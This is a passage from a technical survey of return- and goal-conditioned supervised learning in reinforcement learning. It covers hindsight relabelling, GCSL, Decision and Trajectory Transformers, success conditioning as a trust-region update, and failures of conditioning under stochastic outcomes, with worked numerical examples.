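| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The agent now pulls the wrong lever 43% of the time when asked for B, and its success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Further rounds lower it towards 0.30. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because the network has learned the relabelled data exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues base their proof on an example with two goals and a continuous range of actions, where a single round reduces the return by 13%.

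Their fix is to divide out the average. They train a second network, π_N, to predict actions from the same data without any goal, and then use

π̃(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

For goal B, the ratio is 0.43/0.50 for lever 1 and 0.57/0.50 for lever 2. These ratios are in the proportion 3 to 4, as are the levers' true chances of producing B. The old policy for B never pulled lever 1, so multiplying it by the ratio keeps the agent on lever 2. An agent that started undecided between the levers would choose lever 2 in 57% of pulls after one round and 64% after two.

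To prove that this works in general, Eysenbach and colleagues also have to discard some of the relabelled trajectories. They keep a trajectory only if the policy for the new goal would produce it as often as the policy for the old goal, to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The final policy's return is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² below the best possible, where γ is the per-step discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 19,800ε, and the best possible return is 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is tiny. They don't use this filter in their main experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

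The fix gave a median improvement of only 3% on the five tasks from the GCSL paper. Eysenbach and colleagues then made the data less balanced. The median improvement was 149% when the recorded agent took its preferred action only 5% of the time, and 62% when they restricted the goals to a skewed subset. They suspect the original tasks were accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. In a small navigation problem where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, ordinary relabelled imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal.

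These failures don't contradict the proof by Ghosh and colleagues. The levers have random outcomes, which the proof excludes, and the number of steps matters in the navigation problem but not in GCSL's objective. Averaging is also harmless when different goals take the agent through different states or call for similar actions. Still, the failures are evidence against treating the goal input as a goal slot, because how well the agent achieves one goal depends on how often it was pursuing the others when the data were collected.

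GCSL also discards some of the information in a failed attempt. The trip to the garage is evidence that the wrong turn was a bad way to reach the kitchen, but the relabelled example no longer includes the kitchen as the goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) proposes a version of GCSL that adds this negative evidence.

### Returns and goals under one objective

Relabelling works with any quantity that a program can compute from the rest of a trajectory. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, write this quantity as I(τ) and look for a policy that minimises

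E [ D(I(τ), z) ]

where z is the request, τ is the trajectory that the policy produces when given z, and D is a measure of distance. For a recorded trajectory, setting z to I(τ) makes the distance zero, so the recording becomes a perfect example for that request. Different choices of I give different methods.

| Statistic of the future | Method |
|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Decision Transformer |
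| Final state | GCSL, hindsight experience replay |
| Histogram of rewards or of a feature such as speed | Categorical Decision Transformer |
| The whole sequence of states | Bi-directional Decision Transformer |

Furuta and colleagues introduced the last two. The Bi-directional version uses a second transformer to process the target trajectory in reverse and turn it into the request.

The common objective makes it easy to invent new kinds of request, but imitation doesn't necessarily minimise that objective. In the lever example, every relabelled pull is a perfect example of its outcome, but the policy that imitates these pulls reaches B less often than it could.

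A histogram can express requests that a sum can't. Furuta and colleagues trained on recordings of HalfCheetah running at speeds from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.1, and left out 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. They then requested the missing speeds and measured the distance between the requested and achieved speed histograms. The average distance was 0.14 for the Categorical version and 0.86 for a Decision Transformer that received only the sum of the speeds. This is good evidence of interpolation, since each missing speed had neighbours 0.1 away in the data, but it doesn't test requests outside the recorded range.

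In a harder test, the body had to run forwards and then do backflips within one episode, although each recording contained only one of these behaviours. The Categorical version came closer to the target (1.63) than the Decision Transformer (2.70). A behaviour-cloning baseline designed for several tasks did about as well (1.66), so the histogram isn't the only input that makes this possible.

Richer requests are also harder to write. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT-JEPA* that the Generalized Decision Transformer still needs someone to specify a suitable future at test time. Their own model predicts a summary of the future from the recent past and conditions the actions on that prediction. The user no longer has to specify a future, but also can't enter a goal. To make the model pursue a new reward, they fine-tune it in the environment using a learned value function.

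### A robot arm with a goal and a return

A network can also receive a goal and a return together. Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated Franka Panda robot arm. Each state token contains the ordinary observation, the desired goal and the goal achieved so far, such as a cube's current position. The sequence still includes a return token, but at test time they always set the target return to 0, the best possible value, so the user changes only the goal.

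The training data were a million steps recorded from trained expert agents. Training used the goals those agents were given, without relabelling. Gajewski and colleagues also trained a behaviour-cloning policy on the same data and an online value-based agent with hindsight experience replay for the same number of steps. With dense rewards, the arm loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal, and with sparse rewards it gets −1 at every step until it succeeds. All three methods always succeeded at moving the hand to a point. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for the two harder tasks.

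| Task and reward | Decision Transformer | Cloning | Online agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, dense | 99.5 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Pick and place, dense | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Push, sparse | 95.0 | 94.6 | 99.5 |
| Pick and place, sparse | 97.8 | 94.9 | 77.0 |

The Decision Transformer clearly beats the online agent in one case and loses to it in another. Cloning is never more than 4 points behind the Decision Transformer, so on expert data the return token and the transformer add little. The cloned policy could hardly reach these rates without seeing the goal, which suggests that the goal input accounts for most of the performance.

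Gajewski and colleagues then kept the dataset at a million steps but replaced part of the expert data with random movements, testing 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% expert data. With 25% expert data, the Decision Transformer still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the harder tasks, but its success rate dropped sharply with less.

Gajewski and colleagues suggest that attention helps the network to connect actions with distant results. The return token could explain the result equally well. Random movements almost never move a cube to its target, so they have low returns, and a target return of 0 steers the network towards the expert quarter of the data. On this reading, the return selects competent behaviour and the goal selects the destination. Lowering the target return while keeping the goal fixed would test this, but they didn't run that experiment. They also don't report results for goals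 outside the range of the training data.

### How the Trajectory Transformer works

All the models so far in this section map a request to an action in one pass. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which is trained on the same kind of recordings but predicts everything in them. It appeared at about the same time as the Decision Transformer and is often mentioned with it, but it can choose actions very differently.

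Janner and colleagues first turn each recording into a sequence of tokens, as in a language model. They sort each number in a state or an action into one of a fixed set of bins, so that each number becomes one token. With N numbers in a state and M in an action, each time step takes N + M + 1 tokens, the last one for the reward. A body with 11 state variables and 3 motors therefore takes 15 tokens per time step, or 16 with a token for the return-to-go.

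The choice of bins can greatly affect the score. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the model scored 40.8 with bins of equal width and 95.0 with bins that each hold an equal share of the data. The speeds in this dataset cover a wide range, so the equal-width bins were too coarse for the expert's precise movements.

The network learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Its loss therefore covers states and rewards as well as actions, while the Decision Transformer's loss covers only actions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast. The trained network models whole trajectories, so it can predict what the recorded agent would do next and what would happen to it. When trained on data from a simulated humanoid, it made predictions that still looked like real trajectories after 100 steps. Janner and colleagues couldn't get a conventional one-step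 model to stay accurate for more than a few dozen steps.

The Trajectory Transformer chooses actions with *beam search*, a standard procedure for generating text. The program keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each one in several ways, scores the results and keeps only the best. Once the sequences extend far enough ahead, the agent carries out the first action of the best one, observes the new state and repeats the search. The agent's goal depends on how the program scores the sequences and what it places at the start of them.

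If the score is the probability of the sequence, the agent imitates the recordings. In this mode, an agent trained on expert data achieved 104% of the expert's return on Hopper and 109% on Walker.

For goal-reaching, Janner and colleagues keep the same score but put the desired final state at the start of the sequence. During training, this is the state where the recorded trajectory ended, so the method is again hindsight relabelling. In the four-state example, the likely first action is a₁ if the sequence starts with s₃ and a₂ if it starts with s₂. They tested this in a simulated four-room environment, using data from an agent that could already reach goals. They show the resulting routes as drawings and don't report success rates.

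For offline reinforcement learning, the program generates likely next steps and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward. Counting only rewards within the search would make the agent short-sighted, so the score also includes the predicted return after the search's last step. In the following example, the numbers are invented and the program keeps two sequences at a time.

| Sequence | Reward so far | Predicted return afterwards | Score |
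|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Straight | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Left, then left | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Straight, then left | 4 | 2 | 6 |

After one step, going left looks best, and the program drops the sequence that starts with going right. After two steps, the best sequence starts with going straight, so the agent goes straight. The network predicts the return instead of receiving a target return as input, and the program searches for the highest predicted return it can find.

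Because this is planning with a learned model, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, leave the Trajectory Transformer out of return-conditioned learning. Janner and colleagues also describe the method as a fairly simple planning algorithm. Furuta and colleagues list it among the methods that imitate relabelled data, a description that fits its goal-reaching mode but not its reward-seeking one. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses it alongside the Decision Transformer in an overview, but notes that it adds a search.

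On the nine locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer with equal-share bins averaged 78.9, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. But planning can take several seconds per action when the network has to process a long history.

### Which parts of a factored agent planning restores

In its reward-seeking mode, the Trajectory Transformer has the three parts of a factored agent. The network predicts what will happen, the predicted rewards and returns score each possibility, and beam search compares the scores. An engineer can compare the predicted states with what happens, which isn't possible with a Decision Transformer. The engineer can also change the score without changing the network's weights or predictions.

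Janner and colleagues made one such change on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Few recordings cover the whole route, so an agent has to combine parts of several. The transformer's own predicted returns were too uninformative to guide the search, so the researchers replaced them with a value function trained by IQL. The combination averaged 84.0, against 63.2 for IQL alone and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer. The transformer did not have to be retrained to use the new value function, but the goal stayed the same, and the researchers didn't test whether the same model could plan for a different one.

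The separation is also incomplete in other ways. The same weights produce the predicted states and rewards and the proposed actions. Because the proposals follow the recorded behaviour, the search rarely considers an action that the recorded agent would not have taken. Janner and colleagues count this restriction as an advantage, because a search over arbitrary actions tends to find ones whose results the model overestimates. The restriction also means that a new goal is achievable only if the recorded agent sometimes did the kind of thing the goal requires.

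The goal-reaching mode has a more basic problem: every prediction after the goal state depends on it, including predictions of what the world will do. If a door jams half the time, it still opened in every recording that ended in the room behind it. A model whose sequence starts with that room as the goal will therefore predict that the door opens, whereas with no goal it would assign even odds. Because changing the goal changes the implied belief about the door, this mode fails the second of the four tests for a goal slot whenever outcomes depend on chance.

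When the reward-seeking mode generates a next step, it still gives the door an even chance of opening. But the search compares sequences of predicted states as well as actions, so it can favour a sequence just because the door opened in it. A planner that averaged over the possible results of each action would avoid this.

The predicted return that guides the search is also specific to the original reward, like any learned value function. A new destination in AntMaze would therefore need a new value function, even though the model's predictions of how the robot walks would still apply.

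## What a policy conditioned on success computes

With unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly, Bayes' rule determines exactly which action probabilities a return-conditioned policy learns.

### Habit multiplied by likelihood

Brandfonbrener and colleagues write the ideal policy as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the target return and β is the behaviour policy. The first factor is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s. The second is how often return g followed that action. The denominator is how often g followed from s at all. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one.

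Suppose that a recorded agent usually went left at a junction, although a return of 10 was much more likely after going right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| How often the recorded agent went this way | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a return of 10 afterwards | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Policy when the target is 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A planner that knew these odds and aimed for 10 would always go right. The conditioned policy goes left more than half the time, because the recorded agent nearly always went left. If behavior after the junction stays the same, conditioning raises the chance of getting 10 from 8.5% to about 21%, compared with 40% for the planner.

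The product combines the recorded agent's habits, the world's response to actions and the user's goal. The likelihood P(g | s, a) depends on what the recorded agent did later in the episode as well as on the world. A chess move that wins only with an accurate follow-up has a low likelihood of winning if the recorded players usually missed it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that this likelihood is a fuller form of the behaviour policy's value function, which gives the distribution of returns after an action instead of the average.

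The interface is unfactored in the sense that the network outputs only the normalised product. For example, suppose a policy goes left 80% of the time when the user asks for success. The recorded agent may have gone left half the time and succeeded four times as often when it did as when it went right. Or it may have gone left 80% of the time with no effect on success. Both cases produce the same policy for that request. An engineer who also trains a network without a target can divide the conditioned policy by the unconditioned one to recover the relative likelihoods, as the correction by Eysenbach and colleagues does. These likelihoods still include the effects of the recorded agent's later mistakes.

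The formula does have one property that a goal slot should have. Changing the target changes which likelihood the policy uses, but does not change the recorded habits and statistics.

When the data come from several agents, the target also affects whose habits the policy copies. Suppose an expert and a beginner reach a state equally often, and from there the expert gets a high return 80% of the time and the beginner 10%. Given a high return, the probability that the expert was playing is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. A policy conditioned on a high return therefore mostly copies the expert, including any habits that have nothing to do with the return. The same calculation explains the Walker result of Emmons and colleagues, where the target selected one of two recorded gaits.

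### The optimisation problem behind imitating success

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asked what problem such a policy solves, if it doesn't find the optimal one. He studied the case where an episode either succeeds or fails. It includes a common way of training language models, in which developers sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Bayes' rule gives

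π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where π₀ is the behaviour policy, V(s) is its chance of success from state s, and Q(s, a) is its chance of success if it takes action a first. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action.

A simple way to estimate how much a new policy π would improve on π₀ is to add up its advantages over the states that π₀ visits:

L(π) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a)

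where d(s) is the expected number of visits to s. The estimate becomes unreliable when π differs a lot from π₀, because π then reaches other states. *Trust-region* methods therefore maximise L while limiting how far the policy can move. PPO and the closely related TRPO work on this principle, and their users choose the limit.

Russo proves that success conditioning is the exact solution to a trust-region problem in which the data set the limit:

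maximise L(π) subject to Σₛ d⁺(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) I(s)

Here d⁺(s) counts visits in successful episodes only. The chi-squared divergence χ²(s) measures how far the new policy has moved, and I(s), which Russo calls *action-influence*, measures how much the recorded agent's choice of action affected its chance of success:

χ²(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) (π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)²

I(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) (A(s, a)/V(s))²

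To prove this, let x be the relative change in an action's probability, π/π₀ − 1, and let y be its relative advantage, A/V. Apart from constants, the objective is the average of xy, and the constraint is that the average of x² can't exceed the average of y². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of xy is at most the average of y², and it reaches this maximum when x = y. Bayes' rule gives x = y because it multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, which equals 1 + A/V.

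The same substitution shows that three quantities are equal at every state:

Σₐ π₊(a | s) A(s, a) / V(s) = χ²(s) = I(s)

The first is the relative improvement from following π₊ for one step, the second is the size of the policy change, and the third is the action-influence. So the policy changes only as much as it improves, and it can improve only as much as the recorded agent's choices affected the outcome.

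Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a problem with one decision and no later steps. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time. Conditioning on success gives arm 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.495/0.5 = 0.495 and arm 2 a probability of 0.505. The new success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

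Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. Each arm's relative advantage has magnitude 0.01, so the action-influence is 0.01² = 0.0001. The policy change and the relative improvement are also 0.0001, so the success rate rises from 0.5 by 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. More data wouldn't close more of the gap, even though enough data would clearly show which arm is better.

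### How cautious the update is

In longer episodes, gains at later steps add to those at earlier ones, so the relative improvement from each state is at least I(s). Exact conditioning therefore never lowers the recorded agent's success rate. When it fails, it hardly changes the policy. An engineer can detect this before deployment, without new trials, by calculating the size of the change from the recorded and conditioned policies' action probabilities at states in successful recordings.

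The identity also implies that a target cannot change the action in a state where the recorded agent always took the same one, because the action-influence there is zero for every definition of success. A planner with an accurate world model could still choose a different action.

Chi-squared divergence rises steeply when a policy shifts toward rare actions. In Russo's example, the recorded agent chose among three actions in a state, taking them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Switching entirely to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.04, and switching entirely to the rare one gives 49. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which several other methods use, is 0.71 and 3.9 for the same switches. For an action with a small probability δ, a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence allows the new probability to grow to the order of √δ, while a fixed limit on forward Kullback–Leibler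 divergence allows the much larger 1/log(1/δ). TRPO uses the reverse divergence, which is infinite if the policy drops an action completely, whereas success conditioning can drop bad actions with a small chi-squared divergence.

Success conditioning can still make very large changes, because the budget depends on the data. If only the 2% action ever succeeds, the action-influence is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, exactly the amount needed to switch to it entirely. Something similar happened in Key-to-Door, where the recorded actions were random and rarely succeeded. When actions have deterministic results and success is possible from the start, exact conditioning succeeds every time, for the reason that Ghosh and colleagues gave for GCSL. The Decision Transformer succeeded slightly less often in Key-to-Door because its fit was imperfect.

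Russo also bounds the cost of an imperfect fit. If a trained policy's prediction loss on successful episodes exceeds the best possible loss by Δ per episode, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(MΔ/2)

where M is the largest ratio between how often successful recordings visit a state and how often π₊ visits it. With deterministic transitions, M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Where chance matters, M can be much larger, because successful recordings include lucky events that copying the actions won't reproduce. Apart from this bound, the theory assumes exact conditioning and doesn't address limited data or the errors of a large network.

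### When the return is a number

Most tasks in this literature have returns rather than successes and failures. Russo extends the theory to them by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its return. Any policy's probability of success then equals its expected return, so the improvement guarantee also applies to the expected return. Using these labels, which he calls faithful, has the same effect as training on every trajectory, weighted in proportion to its return.

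In practice, people usually pick a threshold and count every trajectory above it as a success, as in cloning the best 10% of the data. The Decision Transformer does something similar, but asks for a particular return rather than anything above a threshold. Russo treats such criteria as proxies for the real objective, and derives how much the improvement at a state changes when a proxy replaces the faithful labels:

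improvement with the proxy / improvement with faithful labels = √(Ĩ/I) × ρ

Here Ĩ is the action-influence calculated with the proxy, and ρ is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the true objective. A proxy helps if it separates the actions more sharply without ranking them wrongly.

Russo's example is a bandit with 100 arms, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One special arm gives rewards that average 0.9 and are usually close to that. The other 99 arms are volatile, with rewards that average 0.5 but are mostly near 0 or 1. Russo gives the volatile arms reward distributions of different shapes, but the table simplifies this by using the shape in the middle of his range for all of them.

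| What counts as success | Volatile arm succeeds | Special arm succeeds | Share of pulls on special arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives more than twice the improvement of the faithful labels, because the special arm nearly always passes it and the volatile arms usually don't. At 0.99, a volatile arm is about four times as likely to pass as the special arm, so conditioning favours the volatile arms and the expected reward falls below that of the recorded behaviour. The drop is small here only because the volatile arms still average 0.5. Even with the 0.8 threshold, the policy's expected reward is far below the best possible reward of 0.9.

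The guarantee against getting worse therefore applies to whatever the user has defined as success. When the target return is 40, success means scoring exactly 40. The ideal policy is at least as likely to score 40 as the recorded agent was, but its average return may be lower. The guarantee is also weaker than a user would want for steering, since raising the probability of scoring 40 from 1% to 2% satisfies it.

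### Repeating the update for one goal

One round of conditioning can change the policy very little, so a natural next step is to run the new policy, collect its successes and condition again. In Russo's two-armed bandit, each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. After 230 rounds, the agent pulls it 99% of the time.

Russo shows that this process is closely related to REINFORCE, the basic *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts a network's weights in the direction that most increases the expected reward. Let ℓ be the loss for predicting the actions in successful episodes, and let J be the policy's success rate. At the moment when the network is still identical to the policy that collected the data,

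−∇ℓ = ∇J / J

so a step that improves the imitation is also a REINFORCE step, apart from its size. If the agent collects fresh episodes after every step, repeated success conditioning is REINFORCE.

The methods differ when the network takes several training steps on the same episodes. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the episodes, so a policy-gradient method needs a correction before it can reuse them. Success conditioning can reuse them without a correction because its target is still π₊, which depends only on the old policy. This is useful when collecting and judging episodes takes more resources than training.

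Russo leaves open whether repeated conditioning converges to the best policy, noting that it could get stuck because nothing in the procedure forces exploration. An earlier proof gives a partial answer. Russo's update multiplies each action's probability by its Q-value, as does an older method called *reward-weighted regression*. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, cite a proof that this recursion converges to an optimal policy. The result should carry over to exact conditioning in finite environments if the first policy gives every action some probability. With limited data, though, a good action may be missing from one round's successes. An exact fit then gives it a probability of zero, which later rounds can't raise.

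### Repeating the update for many goals

Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour that produced the data. When relabelled data come from several goals, that behaviour is the average over those goals. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the lever example, where relabelled imitation made a perfect policy worse.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, studied what happens when an agent repeats this process. They write each round as

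πₙ₊₁(a | s, h, g) ∝ Q̄(s, h, a, g) × π̄ₙ(a | s, h)

where h is the number of steps left, π̄ₙ is the current policy averaged over goals and time limits, and Q̄ is the chance that goal g follows action a under that mixture. The average π̄ₙ doesn't depend on g, so in every round the agent has to relearn from Q̄ alone how to treat one goal differently from another.

Their demonstration has two states, two actions and a single step. Action 0 leaves the agent in state 0 with probability α, and action 1 moves it to state 1 with probability α. Each state is the goal half the time. The best policy takes the action that matches the goal and succeeds with probability α. Averaged over the two goals, this policy takes each action half the time, and so does a policy that acts at random. From either starting point, one round gives a policy that takes the right action with probability α. Its success rate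 is

α² + (1 − α)²

which is 0.52 when α is 0.6, and further rounds don't change it.

The alternative is to keep only the episodes in which the agent reached the goal it was given. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this turns the update into reward-weighted regression. The table compares the success rates of the two approaches at α = 0.6.

| Rounds | Relabel everything, starting from the best policy | Relabel everything, starting at random | Keep only intended successes, starting at random |
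|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.597 |

Keeping only episodes that reached their intended goal leads towards the best policy because the agent's progress on each goal carries over to the next round. But it discards every episode that reached another goal, which slows learning. With two goals, this discards about half the data, and with thousands of possible goals, it might discard almost all of an untrained agent's episodes.

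The problem also occurs outside this example. Štrupl and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that the process can't converge to the best policy if, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching each goal. The process would have to reduce the wrong action's probability to zero, but multiplying by Q̄ can't do that when the action sometimes works. The proof covers an ideal learner with unlimited data, so better training wouldn't solve the problem. The paper's title uses the word "diverge", but the policies in the example settle after one round, at a policy that isn't the best one.

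When outcomes are nearly certain, the relabelled policy in this example loses little. At α = 0.99, it succeeds 98% of the time and the best policy 99%. If e = 1 − α, the loss is e − 2e², which goes to zero as the noise e does.

To study how far this holds in general, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) put upside-down reinforcement learning, GCSL and the Online Decision Transformer into one mathematical framework, and treat the ordinary Decision Transformer as a single round of the same process. The process converges to the optimum in deterministic environments. If an environment is close enough to deterministic, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds is close to the optimum too.

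This has been proved for an unlimited number of rounds in two special cases: when the initial commands and states cover enough of the possibilities, and when the deterministic environment has a unique best policy. The general case is still open, except when the process is modified to mix each new policy with random actions.

This stability can fail in noisy environments. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the learned success rate jump. If the original environment is deterministic, small changes don't make the success rate jump, although they can make the policy jump from the second round on. They take near-determinism as a reason these methods have done well on benchmarks such as simulated robots. That is plausible, but the theorems assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and no approximation by a network,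 so they can't show that near-determinism explains the benchmark scores.

The choice of commands during data collection can also help or hurt. Srivastava and colleagues took their exploration commands from the best episodes collected so far. Štrupl and colleagues point out that if an episode's return is either 0 or 1 and training uses only segments that run to the end of the episode, the command is soon always 1. Every success then comes from an episode in which success was commanded, and the process becomes reward-weighted regression. But if high returns are rare and attempts to get them often end badly, taking commands from the best episodes keeps the agent from collecting data under a moderate command that it could meet reliably.

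### The Online Decision Transformer

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) extends the Decision Transformer so that it keeps learning by acting. The agent first trains on a fixed dataset, then fills a buffer with the highest-return trajectories. In each round, it runs one episode, which replaces the oldest trajectory in the buffer, and trains on the buffer for 300 updates. It relabels the returns in hindsight before each update. Without this relabelling, performance on Hopper soon plateaued at a lower level.

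The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action, which gives it no way to explore. The online version outputs a mean and a variance for each part of the action and samples from that distribution. Training minimises

−log π(a | s, g) − λH

averaged over the last K steps, where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The program raises λ when the average entropy falls below a chosen minimum. This is a direct response to the lack of forced exploration that Russo describes, and it is also why Štrupl and colleagues studied the version of their process with random actions mixed in.

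During exploration, Zheng and colleagues set the target to twice an expert's return. The agent never achieves this return, so after relabelling, no training example contains that target. Russo's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates, as it does for any target outside the training data.

The Online Decision Transformer worked fairly well in practice. Zheng and colleagues gave it 200,000 steps of online experience and compared it with IQL, the value-based method, on eight locomotion datasets with ten training runs each. Its average score rose from 69.4 to 75.6, while IQL's rose from 74.0 to 74.7. Most of the improvement came from Hopper's medium dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. On three of the other seven datasets, its score changed by less than one point. In the simplest AntMaze task, its score rose from 53.1 to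 88.5, about level with IQL's 89.5. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm is guaranteed to converge.

Online training also weakened the effect of the target. Before online training, the Hopper agent's return rose with the requested return up to about 0.85 on Zheng and colleagues' scale. Afterwards, it levelled off at a requested return of about 0.1, and almost any higher request produced the same strong performance, with a slight decline at extreme values. A user therefore has little ability to get a mediocre return from this agent by requesting one. As the agent improves, episodes with low returns drop out of the buffer, and the remaining examples have similar return tokens and behaviour, so the network is no longer trained to act differently at different targets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may be concentrating on a single policy.

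## Why conditioning fails when outcomes depend on chance

A return-conditioned policy gives a recorded action more weight if the requested return often followed it. When returns depend partly on chance, a bad action can get a large weight because the recorded agent tried it many times and was sometimes lucky.

### A gamble against a sure payoff

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a single choice among three actions. Action a₂ always gives a reward of 1. Action a₁ gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. Action a₀ also has a random reward, which averages −5 and is never exactly 1. In the recorded data, the agent chose each action a third of the time.

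In 600 recorded episodes, a return of 1 would follow a₁ about 100 times and a₂ 200 times. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

(1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because the shares stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 recorded steps, its average return at the best target was −0.02, with a spread of 0.24 across three training runs.

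The result also depends on how often the recorded agent chose each action. If it chose a₁ k times as often as a₂, the conditioned policy takes a₂ with probability 1/(1 + k/2).

| How often the recorded agent chose a₁, relative to a₂ | Share of a₂ when the target is 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Equally often | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Twice as often | 0.50 | −0.75 |
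| Eight times as often | 0.20 | −1.80 |

The payoffs and the request are the same in every row. A planner with an accurate model would take a₂ in all four cases.

None of this contradicts Russo's guarantee. With equal shares, the recorded agent gets a return of exactly 1 in half its episodes, while the conditioned policy does so in five sixths. The policy has improved at what the user asked for, but it still takes unnecessary gambles.

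The gamble also shows how a policy can fail the second test for a goal slot, that changing the target should leave the implied beliefs unchanged. When the target is 1, the policy can take a₁, but for an agent that knows a₂ always pays 1, that choice makes sense only if a₁ always pays 1 too. When the target is −6, the same policy always takes a₁, which makes sense only if a₁ can lose, so no single belief about the gamble explains both choices.

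### Which goals a conditioned policy can reach every time

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when the problem disappears. They use the notation of Furuta and colleagues, in which I(τ) is the quantity computed from a trajectory τ, z is the request and D is a distance. A goal z is *consistently achievable* from a starting state if the policy conditioned on z satisfies

E[D(I(τ), z)] = 0

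This is a strict standard, since the policy has to achieve the goal in every episode. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit, a policy that sees the whole history and a goal that the recorded agent sometimes achieved. Such a goal is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Given the history and the latest action, knowing that the episode achieved z must not help predict the next state.

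The proof compares the recorded trajectories that achieved z with the trajectories the trained policy generates. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. In the recordings that achieved z, both are conditioned on z. The policy reproduces the conditioned action probabilities, but the environment supplies the ordinary transition probabilities. If conditioning on z doesn't change the transition probabilities, the two products are equal, so the policy generates trajectories with the same probabilities as in the recordings that achieved z. Conversely, if the policy always achieves z, knowing that it did adds no information about what happened along the way.

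The request for a return of 1 does not meet this condition. After a₁, the agent wins with probability one half, but it wins in every recording with a return of 1. Goals that specify a final state can fail in the same way. In a deterministic environment, every recorded goal meets the condition, because conditioning on the goal cannot change the probability of a transition that is already certain.

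The theorem describes what conditioning achieves, which may be less than what is possible. Always taking a₂ would give a return of 1 in every episode, but the conditioned policy doesn't always take a₂.

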